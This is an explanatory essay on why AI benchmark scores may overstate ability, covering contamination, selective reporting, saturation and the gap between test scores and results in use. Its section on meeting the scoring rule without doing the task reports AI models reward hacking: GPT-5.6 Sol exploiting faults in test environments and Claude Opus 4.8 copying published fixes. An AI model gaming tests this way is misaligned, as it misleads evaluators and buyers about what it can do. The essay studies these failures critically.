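No common standard requires all of this yet. When NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance for benchmark evaluations in early 2026, it said that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were only beginning to emerge. Epoch AI publishes the prompt, the model's response and the score for every question in its evaluations, and shares the code. With records like these, a buyer can run some of the same questions through the installed product and compare the answers one by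 one. If the model got 92 per cent of 200 questions right in the published test but gets only 75 per cent of them right in the product, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the buyer can start by looking for differences in the setup.

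## Scores raised without the ability they stand for

A vendor can report an accurate score for exactly the system it sells, and the system may still know less medicine than the score suggests. The fifth premise is that the ability the score stands for earned the score. There are four other ways for a score to rise:

- Contamination. The training data contained test items or their answers, so the model recalls what it should work out.
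- Training for the format. The developer trains the model on material that closely resembles the test, and it improves there more than elsewhere.
- Selective reporting. The developer tests several times, or tests several versions, and publishes the best result.
- Exploiting the scoring rule, which researchers often call reward hacking. The model gets the point without doing the task.

All of these can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Developers collect training text from much of the web, so they may pick up test items by accident, and a model may exploit a scoring rule against its developer's wishes.

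### Goodhart's law as an argument

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For benchmarks, the law can be set out as an argument:

1. A score depends on ability and on other things as well.
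2. Developers gain from a higher score whether or not ability has risen.
3. Some of the other things are cheaper to change than ability.
4. The people who reward high scores do not notice the difference or correct for it.
5. Therefore developers will raise scores partly by other means, and a given score will come to indicate less ability than before.

The conclusion does not follow if any of the premises is false. Premise 2 is false when a company privately tests models to choose one for its own support desk, because it gains nothing by inflating the scores. Premise 3 is false when the easiest way to raise a score is to build a better model, and premise 4 is false when testers inspect how a model got its points. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) therefore treats the law as a caution against putting statistical measurements under competitive pressure.

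Rankings become unreliable when some developers inflate their scores more than others. If all scores were inflated equally, the inflation would cancel out when buyers compare models.

### Contamination

Suppose that a share s of the items leaked into the training data, that the model gets all of those right, and that it would get a share T of the items right without help. Then

score = s + (1 − s)T

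If a model has seen a fifth of a benchmark's items and answers all of those correctly, a score that would have been 60 per cent becomes 68, and one that would have been 90 becomes 92. Contamination therefore helps weak models most and narrows the gaps between models that have all seen the same items. It can also reverse a ranking, because a model that would have scored 65 per cent will score 72 and beat an uncontaminated model that scores 70.

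A developer can search its training data for the test items, though a plain text search will miss reworded copies. Outsiders usually cannot search the data, but they can compare a model's results on old items with its results on new ones of similar difficulty, or look for details in its answers that the question did not supply. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found such details. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points of its score. Memorization may have raised the score by less than that, if some of the solutions were lucky guesses, or by more, if the model also remembered answers to ordinary tasks.

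### Training for the format

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a rating R for each AI model. On the usual scale,

P(voters prefer A to B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)]

A lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 11 points means about 52 per cent.

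Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena conversations. They kept the amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. A large gain on one test with hardly any on others is reason to suspect that a model was trained for that test's format.

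LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed items and an LLM judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Chatbot Arena. But a correlation across models in general may not hold for a model trained for one of the two tests, for the reason Goodhart gave. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help with Arena-like prompts, but it only weakly indicates how many places a model would climb on the public leaderboard.

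Developers have unequal access to Arena data. When a model answers through its developer's own servers, the developer receives the prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

Training a model for a particular format can be useful, for example if the hospital wants every summary in a fixed layout. But the resulting gain in score is not evidence of broader ability.

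### Taking the best of several results

Suppose a vendor runs the same model ten times on the same benchmark and gets these invented scores:

67, 68, 69, 69, 70, 70, 71, 71, 72, 73

The vendor's model averages 70, but the vendor advertises 73. A rival's model is slightly better and would average 72 over many runs, but the rival runs the test once, gets 72, and its model appears to be worse.

The size of the effect is predictable. If scores vary around an average μ with a standard deviation σ and follow a normal curve, the expected best of N results is

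E(best of N) = μ + a(N) × σ

where a(N) grows slowly with N:

| Results to choose from | a(N) | Expected gain when σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

With ten runs, the expected gain is about as large as the gap between the hospital's two candidates. Anyone can detect this gain by testing the chosen model again, because a new run will score 70 on average.

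When a developer chooses among versions of a model that do differ in quality, picking the highest score finds a better version but overstates how good it is. Suppose the true abilities of ten versions also have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best measured score will then exceed the average by about 4.4 points, and about half of that lead will be real.

### The dispute over the Leaderboard Illusion

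Singh and colleagues examined records of 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models. They found that a few companies had tested many versions privately and published only the results they chose. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

As an experiment, they also entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. Each rating had a margin of about 21 points, so a difference of 17 is well within chance. But a developer allowed to publish either rating will publish 1069, so being able to choose is still an advantage.

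The two sides disagree most about the size of that advantage. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how widely the simulated versions differed, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

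A margin of 21 points implies a standard deviation of about 11, so by the formula above, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points by luck, and fewer with more votes. Gaining 100 points from 10 versions would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65. Chance alone cannot produce that, so gains that large would require versions that voters actually preferred. LMArena's estimate is therefore the more plausible one for luck, but it leaves out what a developer gains by designing versions to please voters. In a statement that The Decoder reported, LMArena called helping models optimise for people's preferences "a positive thing".

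Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena also disputes that it favoured large companies, noting that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. However, it agreed that if more than 10 versions had been tested in parallel, it would label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. New votes remove the luck from a rating, provided that people are voting on the publicly available model.

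### Llama 4 Maverick

That condition failed in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and a different version of it took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement had attributed the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", not the downloadable model. Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* at first credited the ranking to the released model, then corrected the error. When LMArena added the released model, it ranked 32nd, as The Decoder (2025) reported on 12 April. Many models had nearly equal ratings, so the difference in quality was probably smaller than a fall of 30 places suggests.

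Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard's rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then changed its policies.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied claims that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets, writing, "That's simply not true and we would never do that" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His denial of contamination is compatible with Meta having entered a special version of the model.

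Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was critical of Meta's AI division and was leaving to found his own company. But his account agrees with what was already public about the leaderboard entry and suggests that the practice extended to other benchmarks. It does not contradict Al-Dahle, because choosing a different version for each test requires no training on the test items.

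If one version of a model does well on conversation and another on mathematics, a table that takes the best score from each gives buyers a set of scores that no single product achieved.

### Meeting the scoring rule without doing the task

A scoring rule checks for signs that a model has done a task, such as code that passes certain tests. An agent that can search for files and run programs may find ways to produce those signs without doing the task, and a more capable agent can find more such ways.

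In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness, and the result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

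| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A smaller, invented case shows why the estimates differ. A model attempts a task ten times, succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated gives four successes in seven, or 57 per cent. If the model had been unable to cheat, those three attempts could each have succeeded or failed, so its success rate would have been between 40 and 70 per cent. Leaving them out gives a fair estimate only if the model is as likely to cheat on attempts that would otherwise have succeeded as on attempts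 that would have failed.

Leaving out Sol's cheating also removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The highest estimate is an extrapolation beyond the test tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats.

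### The 14 per cent drop for Claude Opus 4.8

In July 2026 Geeky Gadgets reported that Claude Opus 4.8's score on a coding benchmark fell by 14 per cent when testers restricted internet access. The figure matches a result in Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by Cursor, which makes a code editor. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, a drop of 14.1 percentage points, or about 16 per cent of the original score. The study also removed the record of later changes to each project's code, so restricted internet access alone may not account for the whole drop.

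On this benchmark, a model that has access to the programmers' published fix can copy it. Jain had an AI auditor read the transcripts of 731 attempts without showing it which had passed. The auditor classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix.

If 63 per cent of the model's successes were copied, copying accounted for about 55 of its 87.1 points, and counting every copied repair as a failure would leave a score of about 32 per cent. Yet the model scored 73 per cent when it could not copy, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had copied. The share of answers a model copies is therefore a poor estimate of how much its score is inflated, and METR's lowest figure for Sol may be too low for the same reason.

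The 73 per cent figure is itself uncertain. Blocking internet access also removes documentation that an honest programmer would use, which lowers the score, but answers remembered from training still raise it. Jain also found that models tried to cheat more often when the instructions told them to keep working without stopping.

Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point under the same restrictions, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points. Cursor promotes a private benchmark, so it has a commercial reason to cast doubt on public ones, but it reported the largest loss for its own model. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the record of later changes from their test environments.

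### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen even if every point is honestly earned. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists best scores of 98 per cent on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, and 99 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch removed or corrected faulty ones in between, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, its score would have been about 15 of the 41 private problems in the new set, or 37 per cent.

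A score of 97.6 per cent means solving 40 of 41 problems. The Wilson interval for that result runs from about 87 to over 99 per cent, so the result does not confidently distinguish Astra from a rival that solved 38. Even a much better model could solve only one more problem. At this level, a single error in the answer key can decide which model comes first.

A saturated benchmark can still expose a bad model. If every other serious candidate scores above 95 per cent, one that scores 70 probably has a problem. To choose among the others, a buyer needs harder items or a test of the actual job.

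### Private items, fresh items, closed environments and transcripts

The four usual remedies each protect against some of these problems:

| Remedy | Helps against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Contamination and published answers | Outsiders cannot check the items |
| Fresh items | Contamination | New items may be easier or harder than the old ones |
| Isolated environment | Looking up answers during the test | Removes tools that people use in real work |
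| Review of transcripts | Exploits of the scoring rule | The reviewer may miss some, and cannot see what the model memorised |

If the answers to private test items are not published anywhere, testers can give an agent internet access and observe it working with its normal tools. Jain prefers benchmarks built from private code for this reason. But an item is no longer entirely private once a tester sends it to a commercial model, because the developer's servers receive the question. The tester then depends on the developer's promise not to train on it.

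Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faults, as it did with FrontierMath. A builder can reduce this problem by giving independent reviewers access under an agreement and by publishing old items when new ones replace them. Outsiders can then judge the retired items, though they have to assume the current ones are similar.

Fresh items take expert time every month or year, and evaluators must rerun older models on each new set, as with any revised benchmark. Reviewing transcripts takes less human effort now that AI auditors can do the first reading. Their mistakes become part of the result, so people need to check a sample, including attempts the auditors classified as honest.

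Even when a test is private, fresh and isolated, a developer can report selectively by running it ten times and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard ban developers from withdrawing scores and limit how many versions each can test at once, perhaps to three. A buyer with access to the product can also rerun the test.

### Hardt's case for flawed benchmarks

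Hardt accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of benchmarks, from gaming to poor transfer to the real world. "All of this is true," he writes in an essay also called *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He still calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to lock test sets away, but researchers published them and competed on them for years. Image recognition improved enormously, even though by Goodhart's law the results should have become worthless.

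His explanation is that models' rankings carried over from one dataset to another, but their accuracy did not, even when the datasets were similar. The order of models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agreed with their order on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order held on many other datasets. For the most demanding test, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

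It is harder to show that benchmarks caused the progress, because Hardt observes their success in hindsight and nobody can rerun the 2010s with better tests. Progress was possible despite inflated scores because the rankings were stable, so researchers could keep adopting methods that were really better.

This defence is weaker for language models. *Position* (2025), an article against evaluating AI with human tests, notes that rankings are stable only when all the models have the same training data. Developers of language models use different data and seldom disclose them, so one model may have had far more training relevant to the test than another. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before the test. This would compare underlying ability more fairly, but a hospital will use the model as sold, with whatever training it has had. He also warns that when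 a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

Recent evidence on rankings is mixed. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted models' missing scores from their results on other benchmarks. When two models were at least five points apart, the predictions put them in the right order 92.1 per cent of the time. Benchmarks still usually rank models in the same order when the differences are large, though this could be partly because some developers prepare for all of them. The result also doesn't cover the hospital's candidates, which are only three points apart.

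In Jain's results, one ranking reversed when the models could not access the known repairs. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting by 79.2 to 76.3 per cent under ordinary conditions. Without access to the repairs, Opus 4.6 led by 76.1 to 71.6. A buyer who trusted only the ordinary ranking, as Hardt's evidence from image recognition would support, would have chosen the model that was worse at solving the tasks unaided.

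## Whether success on the test carries over to use

The sixth premise is that success on the test carries over to use. The hospital's model may have legitimately scored 92 per cent and still do badly in the emergency department, where doctors are in a hurry and records are long and untidy. Several recent studies have compared test scores with results in use, and in most of them the scores of strong models overstated what people achieved with the models.

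### Predictive and ecological validity at work

A benchmark score may be good evidence of the quality it is meant to measure but still predict poorly how a model will do in a particular job. Predictive validity is how well a benchmark's scores predict results in the job, and ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the job. A benchmark can have one without the other. Scores on a quiz that looks nothing like hospital work could still predict which model writes better summaries, while a realistic test of only twenty records would be too small to predict much.

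Researchers need results from the job itself to establish a benchmark's predictive validity, and few benchmark studies have them. Zhu, for example, tested how well scores on other benchmarks predict scores on economic benchmarks, but did not cover how economic benchmarks relate to actual economic results.

Benchmarks usually leave out much of what happens at work:

- The user. Testers give the model the whole question in clear wording, but people forget details, misspell words and misread answers.
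- The mix of tasks. A benchmark fixes how much each kind of task counts, and an organisation's workload may be quite different.
- Long conversations. Many items call for a single reply, while a patient or a programmer may go back and forth for an hour.
- The checking of outputs. Doctors correct some errors before they do harm, and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.
- Change over time. Vendors update their models, users learn new habits, and patients' records grow.

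*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) cites Meimandi and colleagues' finding that 83 per cent of evaluations concentrate on technical correctness and only 5 per cent assess behaviour over time. It also describes how a capable AI agent can fail at ordering a wheelchair, because the job involves several people and computer systems that do not work together.

Builders could add some of these conditions to a test, for instance by misspelling the questions. But *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can verify certain assumptions, such as whether a measurable stand-in tracks the real outcome. For example, a rubric can show that a summary mentions every drug, but the hospital has to study patients to learn whether such summaries make their treatment safer.

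### Gans's model of uneven ability

Language models can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, examines what this unevenness means for someone deciding whether to use a model. Gans, an economist, makes four assumptions:

1. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
2. The right answer changes along the line as a random path, called Brownian motion. The further apart two tasks are, the more their answers tend to differ.
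3. The model knows the right answer at scattered random points, on average λ of them per unit of length. Between those points it makes the best possible estimate.
4. Users lose value in proportion to the squared error, and cannot see how close their task is to something the model knows.

For a task x between two known points a and b:

expected squared error = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap of length X, it is X/6, so long gaps are worse. Users also encounter long gaps more often than a simple count would suggest. Gans compares the model to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres in equal numbers. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long ones:

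average span experienced = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is stronger when the gaps are random, as in the model. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Users' average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) that an evaluator would get by giving every gap equal weight. A user who cannot tell good answers from bad should adopt the system only if they can tolerate an average error of 1/(3λ). Users can tolerate more error when little is at stake or when answers are easy to check.

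A better model covers more points, so all the gaps between them are shorter but just as uneven. If builders double the number of supports on the bridge, its 2- and 8-metre spans become 1 and 4 metres, and people still spend 80 per cent of the distance on the longer ones. This could explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. Users also benefit from learning where the model is reliable, because they can then use it only there. Someone who refuses to risk any span over 6 metres could use the original bridge's short spans if they could see the supports, but would otherwise have to avoid the bridge entirely.

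The twofold difference depends on the evaluator giving short and long gaps equal weight. If test items were drawn at random from users' real tasks, they would fall in long gaps as often as users' tasks do, and the difference would disappear. Benchmark builders rarely sample items that way, but they don't give short and long gaps equal weight either, so the size of the effect on any real benchmark cannot be estimated from the model.

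A version of the argument that does not need this assumption appears in Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research. A benchmark has one mix of tasks and each organisation has its own. If tasks of type k make up a share b of the benchmark and a share w of the organisation's work, and the average loss on such a task is ℓ, then

loss in use − loss on the benchmark = Σ (wₖ − bₖ) × ℓₖ

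A system's performance in use falls further below its benchmark score when the tasks it handles worst make up a larger share of the organisation's work than of the benchmark. A company that mostly needs what the system does well will get better results than the published average suggests.

### An example with three kinds of task

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to answer customers' enquiries. A public benchmark covers three kinds of enquiry and counts them equally, but most of the company's customers write about disputed claims. All the figures are invented:

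| Kind of enquiry | Accuracy on the benchmark | Share of the company's work | Expected errors per 1,000 enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | 99% | 10% | 1 |
| Question about a policy | 95% | 20% | 10 |
| Disputed claim | 60% | 70% | 280 |
| All | 84.7% with equal weights | 100% | 291 |

For this company the expected accuracy is

0.10 × 99 + 0.20 × 95 + 0.70 × 60 = 70.9 per cent

The benchmark's figures are correct, but the company will see almost twice as many errors as the average implies. It may also choose the wrong product, because a rival model that scores 85, 82 and 80 per cent on the three kinds of enquiry averages only 82.3 per cent and so ranks lower on the leaderboard. On the company's mix of enquiries, the rival would get 80.9 per cent right, ten points more than the leader.

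The breakdown also helps the company decide what to do after buying. Raising accuracy on disputed claims from 60 to 70 per cent would add 7 points to the company's own results but only 3.3 to the public average, so a vendor that cares about the leaderboard has less incentive to make that improvement than the company would like. If staff can check only some of the answers, checking just the disputed claims would cover 280 of the 291 expected errors. Gans therefore recommends that providers report performance by category of task. A domain benchmark reduces the problem by sampling one field of work, but two hospitals can still have very different patients.

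### The same questions with and without a user

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured how much difference the user makes. They compared how often models alone, people alone, and people who had consulted a model correctly answered 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 paid online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The workers earned ten cents for each correct answer, and about half had to try each question themselves before asking the chatbot.

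When the models had to answer with a single letter, as is usual in testing, their scores differed from the accuracy of people using them by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

Users also narrowed the gap between the models. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by 9 when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they had tried the question first. Chang and colleagues found two opposing causes. People often left out information the model needed, which a benchmark always supplies. But they also caught some of the model's mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

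The effect of adding a user varied from question to question. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45, but would have been at least 0.88 if users had made no difference. Even a formula that combined the model's accuracy with that of people working alone predicted their joint accuracy only moderately well (correlation 0.55 to 0.63). Participants were answering quiz questions they had no personal reason to ask, so the exact figures may not apply to a patient with a worrying symptom or a doctor reading a summary.

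### Professionals who made good answers worse

In another experiment, professional experience did not solve the problem. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions that took about 26 minutes on average. Each person worked with one of 13 models or with none, and experts graded the results on a scale up to 7. On analytical and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52 and people with a model averaged 4.34.

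For the same tasks, Merali also had experts grade answers that the models wrote alone. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, and the best models averaged above 6. But people who used the best models averaged about 4.35, the same as people who used weak ones. Users improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. An employer who chose a model for its excellent unaided work would not have gotten better work from the people using it.

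The payment rules may have contributed. Participants received a bonus for a grade of 5 or more, so they had no financial reason to turn a 5 into a 6. They also used a plain chat window with few tools. Neither fact easily explains why they would spoil a draft that already deserved a 6. More likely, many could not recognise work better than their own.

### Code that passes the tests

Maintainers who reviewed AI agents' code for METR approved far less of it than had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) also compares successive models, which shows whether a model that scores higher on the benchmark is more useful to maintainers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Many of the extra patches that passed were badly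 written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more tasks than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

To check whether the maintainers were too fussy, METR also counted a patch as good enough if the reviewer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptance. The results were very similar. Even so, METR presents the finding as a warning against reading scores literally and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

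An earlier METR experiment measured use more directly. It found that in early 2025 AI slowed down open-source programmers, although experienced outsiders and METR itself had expected it to speed them up. The best models of the time could complete 40 to 52 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified unaided. METR thinks the low acceptance rate makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since programmers may still have to rewrite code that passes its tests.

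### Novices in a biology laboratory

Benchmarks also inform decisions about danger. Models outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks and left the safety filters off.

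Four people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five people in the internet group, who had no models (6.6 per cent). This is weak evidence that models make no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. The 95 per cent interval for the model group's success rate relative to the internet group's runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

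Other results favoured the models. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked at a higher rate. In an analysis that combined all the tasks and was not part of the original plan, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

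Novices gained much more when the whole task was on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of physical work, but the laboratory trial offers some explanations. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text. Novices may also have been unable to spot wrong answers. The models also often got the details of one task wrong, a fault in the models that newer ones might not share.

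### Whether old models make these studies obsolete

All these experiments take months to run and analyse, and by the time the results appear, developers have replaced the models tested. The biology trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and the newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Critics can fairly object that we can learn little from such results about the systems on sale in October 2026.

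The objection holds for absolute figures. Nobody should now cite 5.2 per cent as the success rate of a novice with the best available model, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The objection is weaker against comparisons between test and use, because the benchmark scores in those comparisons came from the same old models. A new model's higher score does not show that the gap has closed. People also cause some of the gap, and they will go on leaving out details and misjudging drafts whatever model they use. In Merali's experiment, the quality of the work users produced with a model stayed flat across models of very different strength.

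The evidence on whether the gap is growing or shrinking is poor. METR found that maintainers' approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with the gap shrinking quickly. Users may also get better at working with models with experience.

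Chang and colleagues trained a language model to play the part of a user, and the training raised the correlation between its results and those of real users by 22 to 26 points. A developer could test a new model with such a simulated user before release, which would be faster than a study with real people. But the simulator was trained on conversations with GPT-4o and Llama, and people may talk differently to a model that asks better questions.

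### Where ability did carry over

The clearest successes are in speed. Merali found that each year of progress in models cut the time professionals took by about 8 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in a model's training computation made them 12.3 per cent faster and raised the quality of their translations by 0.18 standard deviations. Better models did not improve the quality of assisted work in consulting and analysis, however.

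Neither experiment tested a benchmark directly, because Merali compared models by release date and training computation. Newer and larger models tend to have higher benchmark scores, so the results are indirect evidence that general scores predict some gains at work. The gains were less certain for work that required tools, such as extracting figures from long documents and running tests on them. Time on those tasks fell by about 4.8 per cent a year, which Merali could not distinguish from no change.

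In *ChatBench*, the model that scored higher on the benchmark also did better with users, but its lead was much smaller. The ranking of two very different models may therefore carry over to use even when their scores do not. There are exceptions in medicine. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* argues that many clinical AI systems with high accuracy on past data failed in practice, while others with modest scores helped patients. It recommends using benchmarks to find candidates for deployment, but never to justify deploying them.

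### Reweighting published scores

An organisation can adjust a benchmark score for its own mix of tasks before it tests anything. It sorts a random sample of recent work into the benchmark's categories, multiplies each category's score by its share of the sample, and adds the results. The sample need not be large. If the insurance company sorts 200 enquiries and 70 per cent concern disputed claims, the margin of error on that share is about 6 points. Since the model's best and worst categories differ by 39 points, an error of that size changes the estimated accuracy by at most about 2.5 points.

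The benchmark's limited number of items creates a larger uncertainty. If the 500 items are divided equally among the three categories, the margin of error is 2.8 points for the equal-weight average and 5.2 points for the company's own figure, which depends mostly on the roughly 167 items about disputed claims.

Reweighting also assumes that each category's score holds for the organisation's own cases. The benchmark's disputed claims may be shorter or clearer than the company's, and reweighting would not reveal the difference. The calculation is good enough to draw up a shortlist. The hospital may not be able to reweight at all, because examination questions include no category for summarising a record.

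### Pilots

The hospital can start with a silent trial, in which the system summarises real records but no doctor sees the summaries while treating the patient. Reviewers later compare the summaries with the records. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for lung disease care, recommends beginning with silent or simulated use and testing the exact version and settings the institution will run. It also points out that drafting follow-up instructions needs different checks from interpreting scans, so success in one pilot does not justify every use of the same model.

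A silent trial cannot show how doctors will use the summaries. Doctors may read them carefully, or they may stop opening the original records. To find out, the hospital could switch the system on for randomly chosen shifts and compare those shifts with the others, measuring how long doctors take and how many important details they miss. Random selection matters because doctors who volunteer for a pilot may work differently from their colleagues.

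A small trial can miss rare failures, just as a small benchmark can. If one summary in 200 contains a dangerous error, the hospital would need to test about 600 summaries for a 95 per cent chance that at least one contains such an error, and reviewers would then have to notice it.

### Monitoring after release

*RESPClinBench* also recommends that institutions keep human review, log the system's inputs and outputs, watch for critical errors and repeat the validation after every update. Reviewers should check a random sample of outputs as well as those that drew complaints, because a fluent summary that omits an allergy may draw none.

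It helps to track accuracy separately for each kind of task. Suppose the insurance company's staff learn to handle most disputed claims themselves, so that the three kinds of task go from 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the system's work to 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The system's overall accuracy will rise from 70.9 to 89.6 per cent, although the model is no better at any of them. A manager who saw only the overall figure might credit the vendor's latest update and give the disputed claims back to the system.

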